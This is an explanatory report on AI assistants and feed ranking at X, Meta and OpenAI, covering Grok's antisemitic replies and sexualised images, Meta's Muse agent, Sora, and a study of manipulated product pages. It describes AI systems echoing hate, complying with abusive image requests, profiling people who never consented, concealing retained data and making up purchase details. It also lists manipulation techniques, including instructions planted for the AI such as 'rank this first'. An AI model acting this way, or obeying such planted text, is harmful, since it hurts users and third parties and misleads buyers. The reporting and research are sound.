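xAI said that it had experimented with these old instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok to speak plainly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and to reflect them in its reply. A third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values in some cases, and to go along with earlier posts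 in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused.

Each line could pass for ordinary style advice, and the damage depended on where Grok was replying. An instruction to match the tone produces a friendly reply under a post about gardening, but another antisemitic joke under a string of them. A developer who tried the instructions on neutral questions might have noticed nothing wrong.

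Hostile posts also affected Grok's answers within seconds, because the software gave the model the thread along with the question. Grok's answer then became part of the thread that the next person replied to. When a platform instead trains an assistant on its users' posts, they can take months to affect its answers.

OpenAI's flattering update had used thumbs-up ratings as a reward. According to xAI, a written instruction to be engaging was enough to cause the problem in Grok, without any such reward. This made the damage easier to undo, because xAI could delete a few lines of instructions instead of restoring an older model.

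xAI also said that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. That is only partly convincing. The instructions may have been the trigger, but a model with stronger safeguards might have kept its replies lively without praising Hitler. xAI didn't publish the experiments, so nobody else can tell how much the instructions contributed and how much the model did.

xAI's explanation does not involve the feed ranker. The assistant wrote the replies, and they would have been antisemitic in a chronological feed too. The ranker may have shown hostile threads to more people, some of whom tagged Grok there, and it may have spread the replies once they attracted attention. Both effects are plausible for a ranker trained on reactions, but xAI released no figures on either.

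### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison described asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. The record of the model's work showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, after which it answered "Israel". Other users got similar results, though not every time.

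Willison found no instruction to look up Musk's views. He suggested that Grok searched for them when asked for its own views because it associated itself with its developer, xAI, and xAI with its owner, Musk. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that Grok should base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

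Here the assistant got the feed's content through search, bypassing the ranker. A search limited to one account returns that person's posts regardless of how Phoenix would score them, so neither changing the ranking weights nor removing Musk's posts from everyone's feed would have helped.

In the same statement, xAI described a second problem. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet. Some of those searches found widely shared posts about "MechaHitler", and it gave that as its name. The posts were news and jokes about an earlier version's replies, but Grok 4 treated them as facts about itself. This feedback loop needed no new training, because the mistake passed from one version to the next through search results. People spread the mistake by sharing it, and ranking by engagement may have spread it further, but the loop would have occurred with any search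 engine that put popular pages first.

Grok's instructions are easier to inspect than its training data, but harder to inspect than they used to be. xAI began publishing prompts for the chatbot and for @grok after an earlier incident in May 2025. In September 2026, the company's list of repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it is now called SpaceXAI, showed that it had updated the ranking code on 10 September but had not updated those prompts since 18 November 2025.

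### Sexualised images in the replies

In late December 2025, users discovered they could reply to a photograph on X, tag @grok and ask it to show the person in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok made the image and posted it in the thread. Most of the people shown were women, many of whom had posted an ordinary photograph of themselves, and some were children.

The practice spread quickly after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times counted about 310,000 images posted by Grok's account in the nine days before his post and 4.4 million in the nine days after. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images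 in that time, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

These figures count images and don't show how many people saw each one. The Center also did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures Grok invented from a description. Even so, the New York Times figures work out to an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

At first, on 9 January, X let only paying subscribers request images in replies. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature, and free users could still make such images elsewhere in Grok. On 14 January X said it had blocked the @grok account, even for subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month.

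Image generation was the main cause. Grok complied with requests it should have refused, and X's remedies limited what Grok would make and for whom. Even if a ranker had hidden all of these images from recommendations, the person in the photograph would still have found one under her own post.

A stand-alone image generator would have done less harm, even with equally weak safeguards, because it would have returned the picture to the person who asked for it, and that person would have had to decide to publish it. On X, a single request both made the image and published it from the company's own account. The requests were public too, so anyone reading the replies learned that Grok would comply and which words to use. People copying these requests could account for much of the growth even if the ranker contributed nothing, particularly with Musk's own post as an example.

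Ranking could have contributed by recommending either the images or the photographs that attracted the requests. The first possibility looks limited under the current rules because, according to Mick, the For You feed takes only original posts, not replies, from accounts a reader does not follow. A reply by @grok would therefore reach strangers only if they opened the thread or if someone shared the image in a new post.

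A comment asking Grok to undress someone is a reply, and the August weights count a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. If Phoenix predicted that a woman's photograph had a 3% chance of drawing a reply from a certain reader instead of 1%, its score for that reader would rise by 0.10, as much as from a 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. The readers most likely to make such requests would then be the most likely to see the photograph. Predicted reports and blocks would lower the score, but only for readers whom Phoenix rated likely to object.

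This calculation applies August's weights to events in January, when X had published no weights, so it shows how the ranker could have helped the images spread but not whether it did. To settle this, X would have to release view counts for the images and the original photographs, broken down by whether people came from the For You feed, a notification or someone's profile.

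## Meta: assistant conversations and the personalised feed

On X, Grok affects the feed mainly by labelling posts and replying to people in public. People mostly talk to Meta AI in one-to-one chats, and what they tell it can change the posts and ads they see. Since July 2026, what people do on other companies' websites can also change their feed and the assistant's answers.

### From a chat to the feed

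Under a policy in force since December 2025, Meta uses text and voice conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and ads. The policy applies to the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and on Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Meta describes a chat as another signal of interest, like liking a page or posting a video.

How much a chat adds depends on what the ranker already knows. The figures below are invented.

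| Person | Chance of watching a video on the topic, before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Likes hiking posts every week and asks about boots | 40% | 42% |
| Has never reacted to a post about migraines and asks about them | 1% | 30% |

The hiker's chat hardly changes the prediction, while the other person's multiplies it by 30. People can ask an assistant about things they would never like or share in front of their friends, so chats probably add the most information on private subjects.

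Meta says that when people talk to Meta AI about their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, it doesn't use those topics to show them ads. It makes no such promise about posts, which it also personalises under the same policy. Christy Harris, Meta's head of privacy, told reporters that existing policies on information people might consider sensitive would "continue to apply", according to a news report copied in techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*. That leaves open whether any of those policies stops a chat about migraines from leading to videos about migraines.

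Even for ads, Meta has to recognise a topic before it can exclude it. Someone who writes "I can't get up the stairs without stopping any more" has disclosed a health problem without using a medical word. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 chats concern health and Meta's software recognises 95% of them. Meta could still use the other 25 to choose ads.

Meta introduced the policy in "most regions" and did not name the exceptions. It combines data from different apps only if the user has added those accounts to the same Accounts Center, the page where people link their Meta accounts. If someone has not added WhatsApp, asking Meta AI a question about hiking there will not change their Instagram feed.

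Within those limits, users cannot opt out of having their chats used for personalisation, according to the report that techyes copied. Meta points them to its ad preferences and feed controls. These let a user hide hiking posts once they appear, but the ranker can still use the chat about hiking. To keep a subject from the ranker, users have to avoid discussing it with Meta AI.

Meta launched generative AI features across its apps in September 2023 and announced two years later that it would use people's chats with them for personalisation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objects that a blog post and a brief email gave people too little notice. It also argues that an existing order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, obliges Meta to assess the privacy risks of the practice.

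### Activity on other websites

Many shops, games and other businesses tell Meta what people do on their sites, so that Meta can show those people more relevant ads. In June 2026 the company announced that it would also use this information to personalise feeds and AI answers, from July in the United States and some other countries. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) gives the example of someone who buys a tent online and then sees more camping videos.

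As Meta stresses, the change involves no new data collection, but the data it already collects now has more effects. A tent purchase used to lead to ads for sleeping bags. Now it can also lead to camping videos and, when the buyer asks Meta AI for weekend ideas, to a suggested campsite. The buyer might reasonably conclude that the assistant was using their feed, when both systems had used the shop's data.

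This complicates the evidence for a joint system. If the same subject appears in a person's feed and in the assistant's replies at the same time, one system may have used data from the other, or both may have used data from another company.

Meta simplified the privacy controls at the same time. It withdrew the setting "Your activity off Meta technologies", which let people disconnect this information from their accounts. It kept "Activity from other businesses", which covers only personalisation.

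| | If a user turns the remaining setting off |
|---|---|
| Ads chosen using outside activity | Stop |
| Posts and AI answers personalised with it | Stop |
| Businesses sending the information to Meta | Continues |
| Meta using the information to improve its services | Continues |
| Disconnecting the information from the account | No longer possible |

Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, notes that Meta's services include Meta AI, and concludes that Meta can train the assistant on this activity even when a user has turned personalisation off. This is Gangwar's interpretation of Meta's privacy policy, and Meta's announcement doesn't mention training. If Gangwar is right, the setting keeps a person's purchases out of the answers they get, but those purchases may still contribute slightly to the model everyone uses.

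### Merging language models with ranking

When Meta presented its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg said the company was "working on merging" language models with its recommendation systems. The project was still under way, and "merging" could cover quite different designs. Suppose someone tells Meta AI that they want to start hiking because their doctor is worried about their heart.

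- A language model could reduce the chat to the topic "hiking" and pass that to the existing ranker. The heart problem would drop out.
- It could turn the whole message into an embedding, as LinkedIn's model does with members' profiles. The ranker might then find posts about gentle walks, but it might also find posts about heart disease, although nobody had labelled the message as medical.
- It could read the chat alongside the candidate posts and put the posts in order itself, as the models did in the YouTube experiment by Ghasemian and colleagues. Meta could instruct such a model to ignore health, and users could correct it in plain words, but the model would have the full conversation in front of it.
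- Meta could borrow only the architecture of a language model and train it on likes and viewing time, as X did with Grok-1. A ranker of this kind need not use chats at all.

Using more of a conversation could help the ranker serve the person better, but it also makes sensitive subjects harder to exclude. A rule against the topic "health" is much easier to apply to a list of topics than to an embedding, where a heart problem and a wish to hike are mixed into the same few hundred numbers.

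The chat policy and the June announcement specify which data may shape the feed, but not what kind of model uses it. They don't show which design Meta is building or whether any of it is running. Meta's public descriptions of Facebook's feed don't identify the design either, because a language model adapted for ranking could produce the predictions they list.

### A more separate assistant

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can manage email, book tickets and buy things for users. People talk to it in its own app or WhatsApp. By late November it had an estimated 11.2 million accounts, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*, and Meta had just launched it in the UK.

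An agent like this is of little use unless people trust it with their email and finances, so Meta separated Muse from its other services more than it had separated Meta AI. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside Meta's cloud and also holds the user's data. Meta says it does not share this data with its advertising system or with other people's agents.

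| | Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Do chats shape ads? | Yes, apart from the excluded topics | No, according to Meta |
| Do chats shape posts? | Yes | Meta's assurance covers ads and other agents only |
| Does Meta train on chats? | Yes | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Main source of income | Advertising | Subscriptions and fees on transactions |

*Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Meta connects Muse to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles to give it context, so data clearly passes from the profiles to the assistant. It is less certain whether data passes back to the feed, but there is at least one indirect route. If Muse buys a tent from a shop that reports its sales to Meta, the June change lets Meta use that purchase to shape the buyer's feed, and the announcement makes no exception for purchases by an agent.

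Meta has also promised a private mode. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that people should be able to use a personal agent without Meta being able to see their information (Fried, 2026, *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*). The mode was still unavailable in early October, when Meta said it planned to offer it later in the year. The virtual machine is meant to keep out other people's agents, but without the private mode it does not keep out Meta.

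Training is the clearest exception to the separation. The security writer Paul Walsh, a fierce critic of Muse, summarises Meta's technical account in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026). According to this summary, Meta collects conversations, the agent's actions and the exchanges between its software components by default, and says it removes identifying information before training on them. If the private mode works as Zuckerberg described, Meta could not collect these records from people who use that mode.

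Muse makes money differently from a feed, which gives Meta different incentives. The company charges heavy users $20 or $100 a month but expects most people to use the free version, and it hopes to profit from a small fee on transactions. Suppose the fee is 2% and a minute of scrolling earns one cent in advertising. A $40 purchase then earns Meta 80 cents, as much as 80 minutes of scrolling. If Muse cancels a forgotten $15 subscription, the user saves $15 and Meta earns no fee.

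Meta can also influence what people learn from Muse by deciding which websites it may open. In October, developers reported that a "safety" blocklist stopped Muse from opening some major news sites, including the BBC. The reason may be legal, since many publishers object to automated access. But someone who asks Muse about the news gets a fluent answer either way, and may not notice that Muse couldn't read the BBC's reporting.

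### The profiles Muse keeps

Soon after the launch, security researchers extracted some of Muse's internal instructions, including one to keep a page for each person in the user's life. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the instructions in more detail. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. It records how they met the user, what they have in common, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group.

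These people don't have to be Muse users. If a man who has been quarrelling with his sister about their mother's care gives Muse access to his email, Muse may keep a page about her and the quarrel. He agreed to that when he connected his account, but nobody asked his sister for her consent.

Muse also looks for users' unstated goals, reviews the day's conversations each night, and notes which prompts work on whom. Its instructions give this example: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." They therefore call for both the memory and the inference that Li and colleagues thought could tighten an assistant's feedback loop. Muse could use the same note when reminding someone to take their medicine or when offering them a pair of shoes.

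Some of this knowledge leaves the virtual machine. According to the instructions, agents "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. A Meta spokesperson told Time that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. Removing the details protects privacy if they are all gone, but the lessons can still help agents influence users. A lesson such as "people who ignore a reminder in the morning often act on it at night" identifies nobody and could make every agent more persuasive.

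Meta did not dispute Time's findings. The spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to people, including what they choose to share about others, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. Even after a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message can stay visible in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this.

Users can read these instructions and Muse's notes in its file browser, which Meta says is intentional. In this respect Muse is more open than a feed, since Facebook users can't open and make sense of the ranker's embedding of them. Time doubts that most users know the files exist. Time's evidence, the instructions themselves, shows what Meta wants Muse to record and infer, but not how often Muse is right about people or whether its nudges change what they do.

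### Leaks and the state investigation

On 20 October, Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats after researchers were able to open 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). A month later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal company posts reporting that Muse had got into encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed meant for someone else. Encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but not from an agent that can read them after they arrive.

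On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) summarises his office's statement, which does not name the other states. Knudsen has formally demanded Meta's documents on how it uses Muse users' data, on its pages about people in users' lives, and on minors' use of Muse and the related age checks. Meta has 30 days to respond. Such a demand comes before any decision to sue, and Knudsen has not concluded that Meta broke the law.

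The investigation follows reports that Muse showed people other users' bank balances. The Montana radio station attributes the exposure to shared chat links, which would mean that users had made the chats available themselves, perhaps without realising how widely. But some Meta employees feared that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts. If they were right, the separation between users, on which the whole design depends, failed. The documents Knudsen has asked for might also show whether information from Muse ever reaches the feed.

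### One health worry, three routes

Suppose Nadia, who lives in the United States, finds a lump in her neck and worries about her thyroid. She might ask Meta AI about it on Instagram, buy a home thyroid test from an online pharmacy that reports its sales to Meta, or ask Muse. The table shows where the information could go in each case.

| What Nadia does | Ads | Posts in her feed | The assistant's later answers | Training |
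|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Meta AI on Instagram | Meta says no | The policy's wording allows it | Meta AI may store it as a memory | Yes |
| Buys the test | Yes, unless she turns the setting off | Yes, unless she turns the setting off | Yes, unless she turns the setting off | Possibly, whatever the setting |
| Asks Muse | Meta says no | Meta's assurance doesn't cover posts | Muse may add it to its notes | Yes, unless she turns it off |

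The row for the purchase shows what the June announcement permits. The announcement does not exclude health, though other rules may restrict the health information that a pharmacy can send.

After asking Meta AI, Nadia might see videos about thyroid disease. Some could help, such as one explaining that most lumps are harmless. Others could frighten her into watching more. If she watches one to the end, her viewing gives the ranker evidence of her interest, and Meta uses activity on its apps to choose ads as well as posts. Information about her worry could therefore reach the advertising system without Meta using the chat to choose an ad. Meta may have safeguards against this, but its promise about conversations does not rule it out.

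She can open Muse's files and look for a note about the lump, which she cannot do with the feed. If the lump is her father's, the note may go on a page about him, and he might never learn of it. If she asks Muse to phone a clinic, another person could also find out, because Meta has tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge" who makes calls, according to Pearl (2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*).

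The Meta AI app used to have a public feed of people's chats, which also revealed some people's health worries to other users. Many of the people whose chats appeared there did not know that others could read them. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes one who had asked about a skin rash.

Nadia will find it hard to tell from her feed whether Meta used her chat. Suppose one post in 500 is about thyroid problems and she sees 200 posts a day. Over three days she has a 70% chance of seeing at least one, even if no system has data about the lump. If the chat doubled the rate, she would see an average of 2.4 such posts instead of 1.2, and she could easily attribute the increase to chance, or to noticing them more because she is worried.

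## Sora, Vibes and generated posts in feeds

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated short videos. Generated posts were also spreading through ordinary feeds alongside human ones. A company that runs an all-generated feed controls both the ranking and the tool that makes the videos, while one that runs a mixed feed first has to work out which posts are generated.

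### Sora's ranking principles

OpenAI released the Sora app by invitation in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. Users described a scene and got a short video with sound. They could put themselves or their friends into it and remix other people's videos. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, described the app as an attempt to win attention from TikTok, YouTube and Meta's apps.

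OpenAI said it would rank videos differently from those platforms. It wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to maximise creation. By default, the feed strongly favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the user was likely to use as inspiration for their own.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the data the ranker could use:

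- the user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes on Sora, and their approximate location
- their ChatGPT history, unless they turned this off
- the views, likes, comments, remixes and "see less" requests a video had received
- the author's follower count and the engagement with their earlier posts
- whether the video was safe and appropriate

Sora was a joint system because its feed could draw on a user's ChatGPT history. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about wedding speeches might open Sora and find comic videos of weddings. Sora users could keep their chats out of the feed, a choice Meta does not offer for chats with Meta AI. But OpenAI's published principles do not list any excluded subjects, such as health or religion, so users who left the setting on had no stated protection for chats about those subjects.

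Users could also describe in words what they wanted to see, because OpenAI had built the ranker with its language models. The app periodically polled users about their wellbeing and offered to adjust their feed. Parents could turn off personalisation for teenagers, whose feeds showed a limited number of videos each day.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a more demanding target in *Sora 2*. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would change the app, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would shut the app down. Altman also promised to help users reach their long-term goals, but added that if someone truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help with that too. These promises can conflict, because a person can ask for angry videos every evening and wish six months later that they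 hadn't watched them.

### Creation as a target

Gizmodo pointed out that people also spend time in the app when they create videos. Suppose making a remix takes five minutes, or 300 seconds. This figure and the others below are invented.

| Video | Seconds watched | Chance of a remix | Expected seconds in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat surfing on lava | 15 | 1% | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| A sitcom opening with room for a friend's face | 8 | 5% | 8 + 15 = 23 |

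A ranker that maximises viewing time picks the cat, while one that maximises remixes picks the sitcom. Picking the sitcom cuts time spent in the feed but raises time spent in the app, so OpenAI's statement could be true even if Sora took up more of people's day.

Remixing is probably a better proxy for benefit than viewing time, since it takes effort and people rarely do it by accident. But videos that are easy to copy get more remixes than good videos that nobody could improve, and a cruel joke about a classmate may inspire many imitations. Besides targeting remixes, OpenAI excluded bullying and engagement bait from the feed.

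OpenAI's two accounts of the feed include no ranking code, ranking weights or wellbeing survey results. The list of signals shows that views and likes could affect the ranking, but not how much. A ranker can use views to predict remixes without being optimized to increase views, so listing them does not contradict OpenAI's claim. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know what the ranker was trained to predict.

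Sora's business model made the claim more plausible. At launch, OpenAI's only plan for making money from the app was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. More scrolling would not have brought in advertising money, and every remix used computing power.

That cost contributed to Sora's closure, which OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026. The app was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned growing demand for computing and said the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics.

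Sora had also become less popular. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts* (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that people downloaded the app 100,000 times on its first day and more than a million times in all, but by January it had left the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States. The app and website closed on 26 April. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

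OpenAI announced the closure six days before the app's first public users could have reached six months of use, so Altman's test was never applied as written. The closure is also weak evidence about whether a feed built around creation is good for people. The app may have failed because people tired of it, because it cost too much, or both.

### Vibes and its route into Instagram

Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), the feed was meant to help people find creative inspiration and try the company's video tools. Users can make a video from scratch, animate their own picture, or change the music or style of someone else's video. Meta said the feed would become more personalised over time, but did not say what the ranker would optimise for.

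Posts on Vibes are public and must be generated videos, so someone who wants to post a generated picture has to animate it first. Users can also cross-post their videos to Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook, where they compete with human-made videos. An Instagram user who sees a Vibes video can tap it to remix it in the Meta AI app.

This lets Meta follow a video from the request that produced it, through Vibes, to the reactions of people on Instagram who have never opened Vibes. OpenAI could not do this with Sora because it had no large mixed feed. In its launch post, Meta did not mention using those reactions to decide which styles its tools should offer. In some regions, Meta can also use requests to its video tools to personalise the posts and ads a user sees, as it does with chats.

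In October 2025, Meta told investors that people were returning to Vibes, use was growing and people were creating ten times as much media in the Meta AI app, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. The tenfold rise is hard to interpret without a starting figure. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) describes Meta's test of a separate Vibes app in February 2026. The test began in Brazil and Mexico, and Meta told reporters that the feed had shown "strong early traction", according to Social Media Today.

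| | Sora | Vibes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Inspire people to create | Help people find creative inspiration |
| Stated ranking target | Videos likely to inspire the user's own | None in the launch post |
| Can chats affect the feed? | Yes, unless the user turns this off | Yes, in some regions |
| Evidence the company offered of success | Colleagues made friends through the app | Retention, growth and media created |
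| Outcome | Closed in April 2026 | Separate app on test from February 2026 |

OpenAI and Meta described almost the same purpose for Sora and Vibes, but Meta measured Vibes' success by whether people came back and how much they created. Those figures would look equally good for a feed that inspired people and one that was merely hard to stop using.

### Counting generated posts in ordinary feeds

Vibes is designed to show only generated posts. In other feeds, researchers have to estimate the share that is generated, usually with software that guesses from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it.

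Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector of this kind and ran it on posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. Their series begins in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, when language models wrote very few posts. Nearly everything the detector flagged that month must therefore have been a false alarm, which makes it possible to correct the later figures. If the detector flags a share f of human posts and a share t of generated ones, then:

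true share = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

The last column applies this formula, taking each platform's January 2022 figure as f and assuming that the detector catches 90% of generated posts.

| Platform | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, October 2024 | Corrected share, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.8% | 37.0% | 40% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 39.0% | 42% |
| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

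The rise on Medium and Quora is far too large to be explained by false alarms. On Reddit, about half of the flagged posts were probably written by humans. Even the corrected figures are rough, because writing that people polish with an assistant falls between human and generated, and some people may now write more like a language model without using one. The figures are also two years old, and newer models may be harder to detect.

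In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 short videos it was shown. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. This estimate covers what the ranker showed, which matters more to users than what people uploaded. But it comes from a single account with no viewing history, so an established user's feed could look quite different.

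Generated posts' share of views can differ widely from their share of uploads. If 40% of uploads are generated, they make up 25% of views when the ranker shows each one half as often as a human post, and 57% when it shows each one twice as often.

### Labels and "show less" controls

A platform can learn in three ways that a post is generated: the poster discloses it, the tool that made the post leaves a hidden marker in the file, or a classifier detects it. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic generated video. X's "llm slop" label for replies relies on a model's judgement.

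All three miss posts. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video that carried a standard marker of its origin to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. One video can't establish an error rate, but this one should have been easy to label, since the platforms only had to read the marker and display it.

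Some platforms also let people ask for fewer generated posts. Pinterest introduced a setting for this in October 2025, covering categories such as beauty, art and home décor. A month later TikTok announced that it would add generated content to "Manage Topics", a set of sliders for seeing more or less of subjects such as sport or dance.

These settings can only work on posts the platform has recognised as generated. Suppose 30 posts in 100 are generated, the platform labels 60% of those, and a user's setting removes 80% of the labelled ones. The setting removes about 14 posts, and the generated share of what remains falls from 30% to 18%, compared with 8% if every generated post were labelled. The user also can't easily tell how many generated posts are left, because most of them have no label.

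Word-based controls have a similar limit. TikTok's keyword filters use AI to catch related terms, so blocking "remodeling" also reduces posts about "renovation", according to ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. This works for filtering out a subject, but a generated video of a kitchen has the same subject as a real one, and its caption need not mention AI.

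Meta's newer controls are closer to the one in Sora. Instagram shows people the topics it infers they care about and lets them change the list. Since June 2026, Threads users have been able to ask privately for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days. The time limit suits someone who wants a break from stressful news during exams, but a user with a lasting dislike of generated videos would have to repeat the request every week. Threads would still have to identify which videos were generated.

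Companies have published little evidence on how much any of these settings changes a feed. A platform could easily test a setting by turning it on right away for a random half of the people who request it and a week later for the rest. During that week, human reviewers would count the generated posts in both groups' feeds.

### Source preference

Such controls would need to be stronger if the ranking models favoured generated content. A ranker or model has a source preference if it favours generated content over human content of equal quality.

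*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a bias in search towards machine-written text. The researchers had language models rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, then ran searches over a mix of both versions. Search methods that count matching words did not favour the rewritten passages. Neural methods, which compare embeddings, tended to rank them above the originals, although both versions answered the query equally well. The researchers suggest that machine-written text expresses its meaning in a more concentrated form, with less noise than human writing, which makes it easier for a neural model to match.

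In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested how language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, make choices on someone's behalf. The models chose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They tended to choose the item with the machine-written description. The order of the items also affected their choices, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

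Choosing machine-written descriptions would be reasonable if they were simply better. To check, the researchers gave the same choice to a small group of people, whose preference for the machine-written versions was weaker overall. This suggests that quality explains only part of the models' preference. The size of the unexplained part is uncertain because the group was so small and the models are now several generations old.

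Neither experiment tested a feed. The results apply most directly to feeds where a neural model matches posts to a user by their text, or where a language model does the ranking. A ranker trained on reactions could also promote generated posts, but that might be because readers react to them more. To tell whether the ranker or the readers favor generated posts, a platform would have to show readers a human-written and a generated version of the same post and compare the ranker's scores with the readers' responses.

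### Rewriting a page to win a recommendation

A general preference for machine-written text helps anyone who uses a language model to write. Sellers can also tailor their pages to the specific model that will read them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how far this can distort an assistant's advice. They wrote 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping feature to collect candidate products and web pages about them. Another model, GPT-5.5, split each request into firm requirements and weaker preferences. It also recorded each product's real attributes, and the researchers had people audit 60 cases. They then gave each product a score:

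utility = α × (share of firm requirements met) + (1 − α) × (weighted fit with preferences) − penalties

The penalties cover safety concerns and missing or conflicting evidence, and α sets the weight of the firm requirements. The reference ranking puts all products that meet every firm requirement ahead of those that don't, then orders each group by utility.

For each request the researchers picked three products that were not the best choice, and had GPT-5.5 rewrite one seller's page about one of them at a time. Everything else stayed truthful. The rewrites used seven techniques, alone or together:

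- claiming that the product meets a requirement it fails
- leaving out a limitation that matters to the buyer
- adding praise that has little to do with the request, such as awards
- presenting the seller's page as an independent guide
- adding evidence-like language that supports nothing in particular
- formatting the page so that the product stands out to a model
- addressing instructions to the AI, such as "rank this first"

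As a control, they wrote a truthful page in the same ten-line format that still mentioned the product's main limitation. The table shows how often the assistant included the flawed product in its top three recommendations. The last two columns cover eight combinations of techniques that a real seller might use.

| Model | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Manipulated, average | Manipulated, highest |
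|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |

The study's headline figure is its largest single result, a rise of 83.2 percentage points (from 12.7% to 95.9%) when Devstral read a page that used all seven techniques. The average rises were nearly as large, at 70 to 78 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did a little better, but its rate still rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

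The manipulation did not usually push the best product out of the top three. Gemma's top three still included at least one of the right answers in 68% of cases, down from 71%. But the share of cases in which its first recommendation broke a firm requirement rose from 17% to 76%. A buyer who carefully compared all three suggestions might still choose well, but one who took the first would often buy something unsuitable.

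The most effective page for both Gemma and Qwen was a comparison that left out the product's limitation, added language that sounded like evidence and made the product prominent. It did not falsely claim that the product met the buyer's requirement.

Wen and colleagues compared Gemma's answers before and after the manipulation to see how it worked. Answers that had begun to rely on the misleading evidence overlooked the product's defect 54% of the time, compared with 7% for other answers. The product reached the top three in 93% of cases when the answer overlooked the defect and in 59% when the answer recognised it, so recognising the defect did not reliably stop Gemma from recommending the product.

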